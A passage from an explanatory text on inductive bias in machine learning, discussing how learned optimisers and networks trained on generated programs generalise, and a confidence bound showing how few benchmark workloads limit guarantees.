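Researchers can also train a bias on many tasks instead of choosing it themselves. A learned optimiser gets its bias from a collection of training runs. The one trained by Andrychowicz and colleagues failed on a network with a different activation function from the one used in training.

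Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem applies directly to this approach. No matter how many workloads a learned optimiser does well on, its success on a different kind of workload depends on an assumption about how that kind relates to the others.

If we make the natural assumption that new workloads come from the same source as the old ones, the sample size is the number of workloads, however many examples each contains. Suppose someone tries 20 optimisers on several workloads and keeps the one that misses its target least often. By the bound used earlier for validation data, we can be 90% confident that the winner's failure rate on new workloads exceeds its observed rate by at most 58 percentage points if there were eight workloads, or 5 if there were 1,000. Benchmarks such as AlgoPerf have eight or nine. A learned optimiser has far more than 20 possible settings, so the same guarantee would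 require many more workloads.

One way to get more tasks is to generate them. Ebtekar and colleagues describe work by Grau-Moya and others (2024), who trained a network on the output of random programs with a time limit, so that it would learn to approximate Solomonoff induction. Cowsik and others (2026) let the program generator evolve together with the network. These networks generalise well to unseen sequences. But many functions agree on all the generated sequences and differ elsewhere, so Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the synthetic data cannot be the whole explanation. The architecture and the training algorithm must already have had a suitable bias before training.
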